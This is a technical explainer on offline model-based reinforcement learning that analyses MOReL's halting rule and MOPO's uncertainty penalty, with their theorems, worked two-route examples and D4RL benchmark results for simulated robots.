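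To find a safe value, let h be HALT's reward per step and let n be the number of steps left after the unknown action. The simulation credits the policy with nh for the rest of the episode. In reality the rest could be worth as little as n·r_min, where r_min is the lowest reward the environment can give. To be sure that halting never makes an action look better than it is, we need nh ≤ n·r_min, or

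h ≤ r_min

Discounting multiplies both sides by the same factor, so it doesn't change the condition. If no reward is negative, the HALT reward can be zero. If r_min is −1, as in the example with costs, the HALT reward must be −1 or less. At exactly −1, both routes total −10, and any lower value makes the policy take the known one. If rewards are known only to lie between −R and R, κ = R is always enough.

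Setting h lower than necessary increases the penalty for false alarms. Suppose a third route in the first example really earns 1.2 a step, for a return of 12, but has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm at step 3. Its simulated return is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (3.6 + 7h). With h = 0 this is about 11.2, so the policy takes this better route. With h = −2 it is about 9.8, so the policy takes the route worth 10 instead.

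### The theorem

Write J(π) for a policy's expected return in the real environment and Jₚ(π) for its return in the pessimistic MDP with κ = R. Kidambi and colleagues prove that every policy π satisfies

Jₚ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2R/(1 − γ) · D₀ + 2γR/(1 − γ)² · α

Jₚ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2R/(1 − γ) · D₀ − 2γR/(1 − γ)² · α − 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

D₀ is the total variation distance between the real distribution of starting states and the learner's estimate of it. The term with α accounts for small model errors on known actions. T is the hitting time, the step at which the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment, and it is infinite if the policy never does.

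The upper bound on Jₚ protects against model exploitation, since no policy can score much higher in the simulation than in the real environment. The lower bound limits how much return a policy can lose to halting. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 181 if the policy takes its first unknown action at step 10, 73 at step 100, and 1.3 at step 500.

The proof uses an intermediate MDP that has the HALT rule but follows the real dynamics on known actions. It compares running the same policy in the learned version and in this intermediate one. On a known action the two next-state distributions differ by at most α, so we can draw the next states jointly so that they match with probability at least 1 − α. By step t the two runs have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is at most αt. Once they separate, their rewards differ by at most 2R per step. Summing γᵗ · αt · 2R over all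 steps gives the α term.

The intermediate MDP and the real environment are identical until the first unknown action. From then on, HALT gives a reward of −R per step, the lowest possible, so a policy's value in the intermediate MDP never exceeds its value in the real environment. At most, halting changes the return from that point from R/(1 − γ) to −R/(1 − γ). Discounting that difference back from step T gives the hitting-time term.

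Now suppose that the planner returns a policy π̂ whose return in the pessimistic MDP is within ε of the best. The two inequalities together imply that, for any rival policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + 4R/(1 − γ) · D₀ + 4γR/(1 − γ)² · α + 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ′]

where T′ is the rival's hitting time. The learned policy's own hitting time does not appear. This is the main theoretical gain over planning without safeguards, where Ross and Bagnell's bound also depends on how far the learned policy strays from the data. If the rival is the behaviour policy and there are enough data to make all its actions known, T′ is infinite and the last term vanishes. MOReL should then do at least about as well as the policy that collected the data.

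Kidambi and colleagues prove this improvement result for finite sets of states and actions. It requires a number of recorded trajectories that grows as 1/d², where d is the share of time the behaviour policy spends on its rarest state-action pair. If d is one in a thousand, it requires on the order of a million trajectories. With continuous joint angles, d is effectively zero, so the result does not apply.

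A bound based on the hitting time is also much tighter than one based on how much time the rival spends on unknown actions. If the rival takes its first unknown action at step 300 and only unknown actions after that, then with R = 1 and γ = 0.99 the hitting-time term is 9.8. The time-spent term is 981, which exceeds the largest possible difference between two returns, 200.

### The bound in numbers

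The α term is weak at realistic settings. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, it equals

2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 198

All returns lie between −100 and 100. With an error term of 198, a policy that scores 100 in the pessimistic MDP could return −98 in the real environment without contradicting the theorem. In the comparison with a rival policy, the term doubles to 396, which exceeds the full range of 200, so the bound excludes no possible outcome.

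Some of this comes from a shortcut in the proof, which replaces 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ with αt. Without the shortcut, the sum is 99.5, which is still half the range. To reduce the theorem's term to 10, the model's error would have to be at most about 0.0005 on every known action.

The D4RL robots have deterministic dynamics, so the total variation distance between a Gaussian prediction and the single true outcome is 1, however accurate the prediction. For any α below 1, a detector that followed the definition would label every action unknown, and every simulated episode would end after one step. The theorem gives a reason to expect HALT to work, but its guarantee does not cover any of the robot policies that MOReL has produced.

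### The loss that no offline method can avoid

A cleverer algorithm could not remove the penalty for actions missing from the data. Kidambi and colleagues construct decision problems in which the best policy spends only a small share ε of its time on unrecorded actions, and yet every policy learned from the data falls short of it by at least

R/(4(1 − γ)²) · ε/log(1/(1 − γ))

The construction is a corridor of states with three actions in each and a reward only at the far end. Most episodes start at the far end, but a few start at the entrance. The data include the action that moves forward from the first state and one action that leads back from the second, but nothing about the rest of the corridor. In the worst case, a policy that has to guess takes so long to get through that discounting removes almost all of the reward.

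Once the data are plentiful, MOReL's loss from unknown actions is at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times the share of time that the best policy spends on them. This upper bound and the lower bound both grow in proportion to that share and differ by a factor of 8 log(1/(1 − γ)), so the researchers call MOReL optimal up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 37, so the bounds constrain the size of the loss only loosely.

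### Replacing the guarantee with a threshold

The ideal detector compares the model with the real dynamics, which the learner does not have. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) show how disagreement between models could replace this comparison while preserving the guarantee. They consider every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and count an action as known only if no two of these models disagree much about its reward or next state. With high probability the real dynamics are among these models, so the largest disagreement between any two bounds the error of each.

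The drawback of this guarantee is that every unrecorded action counts as unknown. In their analysis, a model may assign any outcome to any state-action pair, independently of all the others, so two models can fit the data equally well and still predict very different rewards for an unrecorded action. To predict correctly beyond the recorded actions, a method needs assumptions about how the dynamics generalise. In a neural network, these assumptions are implicit.

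In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks, each of which has two hidden layers, sees the data in a different order and predicts the change in the state. Four networks are a tiny sample of the models that would fit, and the real dynamics need not resemble any of them. To set the threshold, the researchers compute the largest pairwise difference between the networks' predictions for every recorded state-action pair and take

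threshold = mean + β × standard deviation

MOReL tests values of β in steps of 5, from zero up to the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the data. At that upper value, no recorded action is flagged as unknown, which is the practical counterpart of the condition that the behaviour policy never takes an unknown action.

The planner is a policy-gradient method. It runs the current policy in the model for 50 to 200 simulated episodes, estimates how to change the policy to raise their return, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. These episodes can last 400 or 500 steps, unlike MBPO's short branches. When disagreement exceeds the threshold, the episode ends with a single negative reward instead of continuing in HALT forever.

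The single reward given when the episode ends must be at least as low as the worst discounted total that could have followed. If the lowest recorded reward, r_min, is negative, that means at most r_min/(1 − γ). The researchers used r_min − 50 for hopper and r_min − 100 for ant, a four-legged robot. With γ = 0.99, the hopper setting is low enough only if r_min is above about −0.5. The lowest reward in the data may also be higher than the lowest in the environment. Neither problem matters much on these robots, which receive mostly positive rewards for moving forward.

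A more serious gap is that the researchers chose β and the size of the penalty by running policies in the real environment. The learning algorithm never trained on these runs, but a truly offline user cannot tune settings this way. The theorem cannot replace these tests because no value of β corresponds to a known α.

The released code also differs from the published description. Lu and colleagues found that it has no HALT state, uses a different halting penalty and threshold calculation, has a larger policy network, and sets an undocumented minimum of four steps per episode. Such details can affect scores as much as the main idea does. Lu and colleagues say it is unclear whether MOReL outscored MOPO because of its halting rule or because of a better planner or dynamics model.

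### The results in 2020

The first set of experiments covered hopper, halfcheetah, walker2d and ant, with five datasets for each. One dataset came entirely from a partly trained policy. The other four mixed that policy with noisier versions of itself and with random actions. MOReL had the best average return in 12 of the 20 settings, made up of all ten for hopper and ant, two for walker2d and none for halfcheetah. A variant of BRAC, which keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, came second, with the best average return in 5.

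The policy that supplied most of the hopper data had a return of about 1,200. From the dataset without added noise, MOReL learned a policy with a return of 3,642, compared with 2,774 for the best earlier method. When the data came from an untrained random policy, its policy's return was 2,354. On ant, the same change of data cut MOReL's return from 3,663 to 1,001. Halting did not make up for missing data, as the lower bound suggests.

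Comparing MOReL with the same planner run in the learned model without safeguards best isolates the effect of the halting rule. This simpler method did about as well as two earlier offline methods, BCQ and BEAR. But on hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d, its real return began to fall after a few hundred policy updates, as we would expect from model exploitation. MOReL's real return kept rising or held steady, and its simulated return stayed close to the real one and never exceeded it by much. This observation is better evidence for the method than the proof, because the theorem's error term is so large.

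MOReL averaged 64.4 over twelve D4RL datasets. Kidambi and colleagues compared this with 54.9 for CQL, which makes value estimates pessimistic and uses no dynamics model, and 36.6 for MOPO, taking both scores from the methods' own papers. Lu and colleagues note that MOReL's scores come from version 2 of the D4RL data, which contains better hopper trajectories than the version 0 data they used. The 64.4 is therefore not directly comparable with version 0 scores. It is also well below the averages of about 80 that researchers now report on these tasks.

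### Too much caution and too little

Kidambi and colleagues also varied the threshold on hopper, setting it to multiples of the largest disagreement in the data. In these runs, the episode ended when disagreement exceeded the threshold, with a penalty of zero.

| Threshold | Simulated return | Real return | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × largest disagreement | 1,315 | 2,082 | −767 |
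| 0.2 × largest disagreement | 2,480 | 3,244 | −764 |
| 0.5 × largest disagreement | 3,075 | 3,360 | −285 |
| 1.0 × largest disagreement | 3,543 | 3,596 | −53 |
| 5.0 × largest disagreement | 3,246 | 3,028 | +218 |
| No halting | 3,656 | 2,810 | +846 |

The lowest threshold that allowed every recorded action gave the best real return. At a threshold of 5.0, the simulated return was higher than the real one, so the pessimistic MDP was no longer pessimistic. The policy trained without halting had the highest simulated return, but its real return was higher than only that of the most cautious policy.

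At 0.1, the pessimistic MDP was a valid lower bound but was hard to learn in. Kidambi and colleagues explain that sudden endings make the return change abruptly as the policy changes, which makes optimisation slow or noisy. Long rollouts add to the difficulty, because even if the chance of an alarm at each step is only about 0.1%, a 400-step episode has just a two-thirds chance of reaching its end.

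The researchers recommend increasing pessimism when the simulated return is well above the real one, a comparison that again requires tests in the real environment. The table also covers only one robot and gives no measure of variation between random seeds.

A penalty of zero worked here because the hopper's rewards are mostly positive. When an alarm ends the episode, the robot loses the reward it would have collected by staying upright, so an alarm is about as bad as a fall. Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty made little difference on any of their tasks, as long as it was not a bonus. They leave open whether this holds on other tasks, and it would not hold in the example with negative rewards.

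### The survival instinct

When HALT is worse than any real future, a policy scores higher by staying within the data, whatever the rewards are. In the example where every step has a reward of −1, setting HALT's reward to −2 gives the shortcut a score of −17 and the known route −10. The policy therefore takes the known route, even though the step rewards alone favour ending the episode as early as possible.

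Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and show that it can produce good policies from meaningless rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods. On several hopper and walker2d datasets, the two methods with the strongest theoretical pessimism still produced policies that moved well. In a few cases, these policies did better than those trained with the true rewards.

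A small grid world shows how this can happen. The goal is to reach a key without touching lava. Of 500 recorded episodes, 400 touch the lava and end there, while 100 reach the key, where the agent can stay indefinitely. Behaviour cloning copies the majority and fails. A pessimistic method gives the lowest possible value to any situation with no recorded continuation, so an episode that stops early gets a very low value. The agent can stay within the data for a full episode only by going to the key, so the method learns to reach it whether it is trained on true, zero, random or negated rewards.

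Hopper data have a similar bias because episodes end when the robot falls, so the longest recordings also have the highest returns. In the experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of hopper and walker2d episodes that ended in a fall. If they had kept those transitions, falling would have been a known way to end the episode, and an attractive one when rewards were negated. Without them, falling leads out of the data, so pessimism assigns it a low value.

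The effect disappears when the data contain many ways to survive. Halfcheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, and policies trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or behaviour cloning. On the varied medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than true rewards did. CQL failed with wrong rewards on almost all the walker2d datasets.

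None of the five methods uses a dynamics model, so these experiments did not test MOReL, but the theory covers a version of it that also learns the reward. Li and colleagues prove that the policy is close to optimal for every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards on the data and is at least −R elsewhere. The proof requires the reward for HALT to be −R or less, which is the condition we derived from the two routes. One of these reward functions gives −R for every action outside the data, so a policy that does well under it must rarely take such actions.

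This makes MOReL's scores harder to interpret. Its largest margins were on hopper, where staying in familiar states is nearly the same as staying upright. Some of that success may come from avoiding HALT rather than from maximising the reward. Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a control to separate the two, but MOReL's published results include no such test.

The same tendency can make a policy safer. If the data cover only safe states and some safe policy stays within them, a sufficiently pessimistic method will, with high probability, produce a policy that stays within them too. In a preliminary test on a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded transition that violated a safety limit and trained ordinary offline methods on the rest. The policies did about as well as those from specialised safe-learning methods, although they still violated the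 limits on tasks that involve moving in a circle. But if the recorded behaviour is biased towards something the user does not want, pessimism will keep the policy close to that behaviour too.

### An energy-based method that ends at zero

Researchers still use MOReL's halting rule with other signals. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network that assigns a number, the energy E(s, a, s′), to each possible next state. Lower energy means a more plausible transition, and the probability of s′ is proportional to exp(−E). If a foot might either land or miss, the model can represent both outcomes, whereas a Gaussian network would predict their average. To predict the next state, the method starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it towards lower energy, with some random noise.

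Training lowers the energy of recorded next states and raises the energy of false ones. False states made by adding random noise would be too easy to recognise, so the researchers compress each real next state into 5 or 10 numbers, disturb those numbers slightly and convert them back. The results look like possible robot postures but are wrong for the action taken. The "manifold" in the method's name is the set of such realistic states.

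A rollout ends if the lowest energy the search finds is still above a threshold. The training objective only weakly supports this rule. Adding a constant to all the energies for one state-action pair changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss, so the objective doesn't force unfamiliar pairs to have a high minimum. The evidence that they do is empirical, a correlation of 0.79 between energy and squared error on a halfcheetah test set that included samples corrupted with noise. Fang and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile of energies in the training data as a default threshold, but in their main experiments they set a separate threshold for each dataset, ranging from −10 to 5.

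The final state has a value of zero, whereas MOReL would give it a large negative value. A value of zero is safe only if rewards are never negative, by the condition derived above. Fang and colleagues assume only that rewards are bounded, and they state in a lemma that ending a rollout early never raises a policy's value. The route with negative rewards is a counterexample, since its value rises from −10 to −3 when the episode ends at step 3.

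Their implementation instead avoids the problem by replacing any negative estimate of the next state's value with zero, so ending the episode can never look better than continuing. In a task where every step has a negative reward, however, every next state would be valued at zero, and a short route would look no better than a long one. The approach suits the D4RL robot tasks but would need changes for tasks with substantial negative rewards.

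Halting also mattered less in this method than another component, a penalty subtracted when value estimates differ between ensemble members. On the medium-quality datasets for the three robots, removing the halting rule lowered the D4RL score by 13.5 points on hopper and by about 3 on each of the others. Removing the penalty lowered it by 22 to 38 points. The rollouts last only five steps, so errors can build up much less than in MOReL's rollouts of several hundred steps.

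### HALT exists only in training

MOReL outputs only a policy. The ensemble, the threshold and the HALT state are all part of the simulation, so the deployed policy has no way to detect unfamiliar states. If a push leaves a walking robot in a position unlike anything in the data, the policy network still produces an action, and no mechanism stops the robot or calls for help.

The protection comes entirely from the policy's training, in which it learned to choose actions that avoid HALT in the model. Those actions keep it in familiar states only as long as the real environment behaves like the model. The theorem covers this case, because its hitting time is defined for a policy that continues acting in the real environment after it takes an unknown action.

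An engineer could keep the four networks running alongside the policy and check their disagreement before every action. That would be a different system from MOReL, and it would need a safe response to each alarm. Ending a simulated episode loses only the rest of the rollout, but a two-legged robot has no HALT state to enter and would fall if its motors stopped in mid-stride.

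## MOPO: lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

MOPO lets a simulated rollout continue after an uncertain prediction but subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward at that step. Yu and colleagues derive the penalty from a formula for the gap between a policy's simulated and real returns.

### From one wrong prediction to the whole return

Let J(π) be a policy's return in the real environment, Ĵ(π) its return in the learned model, and V its value function in the real environment. As in MOReL's theory, only the dynamics can be wrong. (If the model also predicts rewards, the reward can be treated as one more state variable.) For one state and action, define

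G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] under P̂ − E[V(s′)] under P

This is the amount by which the model overrates the next state. The telescoping lemma says that

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[ G(s₀, a₀) + γ G(s₁, a₁) + γ² G(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the states and actions come from running the policy in the model.

To prove the lemma, let Wⱼ be the expected return of a run that follows the model for the first j steps and the real environment afterwards. W₀ is the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the simulated return as j grows. The runs for Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only in how the next state is generated after the action at step j, with the real environment used for Wⱼ and the model for Wⱼ₊₁. The difference between their expected returns is therefore γʲ⁺¹ E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)]. When we add up these differences, the intermediate W's cancel, which gives the lemma its name.

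In the two-legged robot example, the model predicts that a leap from a walk ends in a sprint, worth 200, when it really ends in a fall, worth 0. G is 200 for the leap and zero for every later step, so the lemma gives a gap of 0.99 × 200 = 198. This equals the difference between the policy's return in the model, 198, and its return in reality, 0.

A learner that knew G could remove the error by subtracting γG from each simulated reward. Subtracting γ|G| instead would give a return that is never too high:

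J(π) ≥ E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − γ |G(sₜ, aₜ)| ) ]

### Bounding what the learner cannot compute

The learner can't compute G because it knows neither the real dynamics nor the policy's real value function. Yu and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends only on the error in the dynamics. They choose a set F of functions and a constant c such that V/c belongs to F for every policy. An integral probability metric, d_F, is the largest difference between the averages that two distributions give to any function in F. Since V/c is one of these functions,

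|G(s, a)| ≤ c · d_F(P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a))

One option is to assume only that rewards lie between −R and R. Then V lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), and |G| is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance. Yu and colleagues omit the 2, which is correct if rewards are never negative. They prefer this option because the assumption is mild. On the deterministic D4RL robots, however, the total variation distance is always 1, so the penalty would be the same for every action. In a task that never terminates, it would lower every policy's return equally and so would not affect the choice between policies.

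The other main option is to assume that V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. |G| is then at most L times the Wasserstein distance, which does distinguish small errors from large ones. But Yu and colleagues call the assumption "generally impossible to verify in our setting". L may also be very large, because two nearly identical states may have very different values, for example if a foot just clears the ground in one and just catches on it in the other.

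### The theorem

Suppose the learner has a function u that satisfies

d_F(P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a)) ≤ u(s, a)

for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a function an admissible error estimator. The penalised reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a), with λ = γc

Because λu is at least γ|G|, the penalised return J̃(π) is never higher than the real return J(π). The model with this reward is therefore a pessimistic MDP, like MOReL's model with its HALT state.

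Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the policy's rollouts in the model, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Theorem 4.4 says that for any rival policy π′,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − 2λ ε(π′)

The proof takes four steps:

- J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂), because the penalised return never exceeds the real one.
- J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π′), because π̂ has the highest penalised return.
- J̃(π′) = Ĵ(π′) − λ ε(π′), by definition.
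- Ĵ(π′) ≥ J(π′) − λ ε(π′), because the lemma limits the model's error in either direction.

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the rival policy's return, and the penalty then lowers that policy's score further.

If the comparison policy is the behaviour policy, u should be small along its rollouts, so MOPO should do about as well as the policy that collected the data. The theorem also allows π̂ to leave the data when the extra return outweighs the uncertainty. With a perfect model and u = 0 everywhere, the theorem guarantees an optimal policy, although the short rollouts in the practical algorithm can invalidate this guarantee.

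MOPO's guarantee, like MOReL's, is weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total variation version needs λ = 198. If u is 0.01 at every step, ε is 1 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 396, although returns can differ by at most 200. MOReL's theorem gives the same bound of 396 for a model error of 0.01.

### The assumption that nobody can check

The proof depends mainly on u being admissible, which means that u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, including those not in the data. The learner cannot check this for an unrecorded action because the data do not show what happens after it. Held-out transitions do not help, since they come from the same behaviour policy as the training data.

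One exception can be enough, because training steers the policy towards any overrated action whose error u underestimates, such as one on which all the models agree. As with halting, a guarantee made without assumptions about how the dynamics generalise would have to cover the worst case for every unrecorded action. Yu and colleagues analyse the method as if an oracle supplied u, and leave the design of guaranteed error estimates to others.

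A practical signal can be far from admissible. In Singh's measurements of the four-legged robot's dynamics model, about 95% of errors over the first 100 steps of a rollout were larger than the disagreement.

### What the published algorithm penalises

The working version of MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. It then repeats the following steps:

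1. Sample a recorded state and run the current policy in the model for one or five steps.
2. At each step, pick one of the five networks at random to predict the next state and reward.
3. Subtract λ times the largest learned standard deviation from the predicted reward, and store the transition.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic on batches of 5% recorded and 95% simulated transitions.

The signal in step 3 ignores the networks' mean predictions, so it does not measure disagreement. Yu and colleagues wanted to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they took the maximum over the ensemble to be cautious. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". Using the maximum rather than the average may matter little, since in a test with three random seeds on one task, the maximum gave a return of 4,141 and the average learned standard deviation gave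 4,166.

Later texts often describe the penalty differently. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods in MOPO's style typically measure epistemic uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, which is true of many successors but not of MOPO itself. *MOBODY* (2025), which adapts a policy to an environment with different dynamics, penalises the spread of seven models' predictions and cites MOPO as a precedent. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, label MOPO's signal "Max Aleatoric". *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both, and lists MOPO under aleatoric.

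MOPO's signal is easy to confuse with disagreement between the models, because the theorem allows any admissible u and the two signals rank errors about equally well on the deterministic D4RL robots. They could lead to different policies in a random environment, though, because only MOPO's signal penalises noise that the models predict correctly.

### The D4RL results

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, which uses similar short rollouts but no penalty. The table gives MOPO's D4RL scores, with the difference from MBPO in parentheses.

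| Data | Hopper | Halfcheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.7 (+7.2) | 35.4 (+4.7) | 13.6 (+5.0) |
| Medium | 28.0 (+23.1) | 42.3 (+14.0) | 17.8 (+5.1) |
| Medium-replay | 67.5 (+17.7) | 53.1 (+5.8) | 39.0 (+16.8) |
| Medium-expert | 23.7 (−32.3) | 63.3 (+53.6) | 44.6 (+37.0) |

MOPO beat MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets and averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO and 25.1 for behaviour cloning. MOPO did best relative to other methods on the varied medium-replay data. On walker2d's medium data it scored only 17.8, while a version of BRAC, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suggest that the medium data contain too few different actions for the model to generalise well.

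MOPO tuned λ and the rollout length separately for each dataset, mostly choosing between 1 and 5, by comparing the final policies' returns in the real simulator. Its scores therefore have the same weakness as MOReL's.

### Tasks that require leaving the data

Two further tasks test the main reason for using a soft penalty, which is to let the policy go beyond the recorded data when doing so increases the reward. In halfcheetah-jump, the recorded robot was learning to run, and Yu and colleagues recalculated the rewards to favour jumping as well. In ant-angle, the recorded ant was learning to run straight ahead, and the new rewards favour running at 30 degrees. A policy must go beyond the recorded behaviour to do well on either task.

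MOPO's average return on halfcheetah-jump was 4,017, more than twice the 1,809 of the best recorded episode. On ant-angle it was 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 2,333 for the best method without a dynamics model.

Yu and colleagues then changed only the penalty. The table shows average returns, with standard deviations across random seeds.

| Penalty | Halfcheetah-jump | Ant-angle | Halfcheetah medium-replay |
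|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 | 6,406 ± 35 |
| Disagreement | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 | 6,449 ± 115 |
| True prediction error | 3,819 ± 136 | not tested | 6,984 ± 148 |
| None | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 | 6,409 ± 429 |
| None (separate MBPO runs) | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 14 ± 65 | 5,598 ± 1,285 |

Disagreement here was the largest deviation of any model's prediction from the ensemble mean. Learned variance did somewhat better than disagreement on the two new tasks and about the same on the ordinary one.

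The ant-angle result is the best evidence that a penalty can be essential, because both versions without one earned almost nothing. The −981 average on halfcheetah-jump is much less reliable, because its standard deviation is 5,625 and the separate MBPO runs, also without a penalty, averaged 2,971. On halfcheetah's medium-replay data, removing the penalty did not change the average return, though it made results vary more between seeds.

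Yu and colleagues included the true prediction error as an upper limit on what a better signal could achieve, and they conclude from the small gap between its results and those of learned variance that their estimate works well. But on halfcheetah-jump, the true error did worse than learned variance. This may be because, according to the lemma, the right penalty depends on how much an error changes the robot's future return, while the true error measures only how far the predicted state is from the real one. For example, a large error in a joint angle that has little effect on return may matter less than a small error that changes whether the robot is predicted to fall.

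In both tasks, the model rollouts used random actions instead of the policy's, because this worked better. The experiments therefore differ from the published algorithm and from the theorem, in which uncertainty is measured along the policy's own rollouts.

Steeper angles show where generalisation stops.

| Ant's target angle | MOPO | Average recorded episode | Best recorded episode |
|---|---|---|---|
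| 30° | 2,531 | 867 | 2,312 |
| 45° | 2,571 | 1,106 | 3,169 |
| 60° | 841 | 847 | 1,954 |
| 90° | −503 | −902 | 839 |

At 45 degrees, MOPO's return was well above that of the average recording but no longer beat the best one. At 60 degrees it only matched the average, and at 90 degrees it was negative, so the penalty did not make up for the lack of relevant data.

### Crossing a doubtful step

The example with two routes shows how a reward penalty differs from halting. The known route gives 1 per step for ten steps, and the model predicts that the shortcut gives 2 per step. Suppose uncertainty is 0.1 at every step on both routes, except at the shortcut's third step, where it is 0.8. Without discounting, the penalised returns are

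- shortcut: 20 − 1.7λ
- known route: 10 − λ

The policy takes the shortcut if λ is below 10/0.7, or about 14.3, and the known route if λ is higher.

MOReL's halting rule would discard all reward from the shortcut after its third step, whereas MOPO subtracts a penalty at that step and still counts the later rewards. If the models disagree but the shortcut really does yield a reward of 20, a penalty with λ = 5 lets the policy use it, while a sufficiently low HALT reward does not. Yu and colleagues see this as a potential advantage of soft penalties, since the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

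But suppose the third step really ends in a fall, so that the shortcut earns only 6. With λ = 5, its penalised return is 11.5, compared with 5 for the known route, so the policy takes the shortcut and earns 4 less than it would have on the known route. The rewards predicted after the dangerous step outweigh the penalty, but the policy never receives them. If the model predicted 5 per step after the doubtful action instead of 2, the shortcut would look better for any λ below about 44. The halting rule does not count rewards predicted after the doubtful step, so they cannot make the shortcut look better, however large they are.

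The theory avoids this by making λ large enough that the penalty covers any loss of return a bad prediction can cause. The model overestimates the value of the state after the third step by 14, so the penalty there must be at least 14. With u = 0.8, λ must be at least 17.5, and that value is enough to make the policy choose the known route.

Such a large λ can also make falling score better than walking. At λ = 17.5, the known route earns 1 − 1.75 = −0.75 per step, or −7.5 in total. If the robot can end the episode with a familiar fall on its first step, it scores −0.75. A HALT reward of zero creates the same incentive when ordinary rewards are negative.

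Whether halting or penalising works better depends on what happens after an uncertain step. Lu and colleagues suggest penalising single transitions without stopping, because rollouts can recover from spikes in error. However, the state after a spike may be plausible and still be one that the real robot would not have reached. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Kidambi and colleagues compared halting and penalties with the same dynamics models and planner, so their scores do not show which is better.

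### A penalty of the wrong size

MOPO's worst result was on Hopper's medium-expert data, where it scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for behaviour cloning. Half of these data come from an expert, so even the mixture of policies that produced them should average around 50 or more. The theorem implies that MOPO should roughly match this mixture, but it scored well below that.

Lu and colleagues later reached 105.8 on the same dataset with the same kind of signal, the largest learned standard deviation. They raised λ from 1 to 39, lengthened the rollouts from 5 steps to 43 and increased the ensemble from 7 networks to 12. The signal was therefore good enough for a high score, but because they changed all three settings together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from λ. Yu and colleagues had tried λ = 5 with short rollouts and found nothing better than their published setting,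 which suggests a modest increase in λ alone was not enough.

The leap example shows why λ = 1 can be too small. The false leap is worth 198 in the model and walking is worth 100, so the policy will walk only if the penalty for leaping exceeds 98. This requires u to be above 98 for that one action when λ = 1, but only above about 2.5 when λ = 39. A small λ can discourage a policy that relies on errors at every step, because the penalties add up to 100 steps' worth after discounting. It protects much less against a single error with a large, lasting payoff.

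A penalty can also be too large. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), an earlier version of the work whose dynamics model Singh examined, trained a four-legged robot with a penalty on disagreement. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high simulated rewards but failed in the test environment, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made only small movements. A value of 1 worked well. The usable values therefore spanned less than a factor of four, and Li, Krause and Hutter warn that other tasks may need different ones.

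The effect of a given λ depends on the units of u. Singh found that the formula in this work subtracts the variance of the models' predictions, while the released code subtracts the standard deviation. The first author confirmed that the standard deviation was intended. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so using the variance makes the penalty ten times smaller for the same λ.

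### How much tuning can gain

For each D4RL dataset, Lu and colleagues chose the uncertainty signal, the rollout length, the number of models and λ by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. The average score rose from 34.2 for their own version of MOPO to 65.2, with statistically significant gains on nine of the twelve datasets.

The selected values of λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the signals have different scales. Rollout lengths ranged from 5 to 47 steps, and long rollouts often went with large penalties. Lu and colleagues explain that a longer rollout has more chances to include a bad prediction, but if the penalty handles those predictions properly, the policy gets more training on states it reaches itself.

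This search took about 200 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset and relied on scores from the real simulator.

In a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues used the same setup for all twelve datasets, with ten models, the ensemble standard deviation and rollouts of 20 steps. They adjusted λ during training to bring the average penalty λu to a target of 1. This corrects for differences in the signal's overall scale, since a signal five times smaller gets a λ five times larger. The average score was 49.0, 43% above MOPO with separate settings for each dataset. Taking the better of two setups on each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but a user would again need the real environment to know which was better.

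### Choosing λ without the environment

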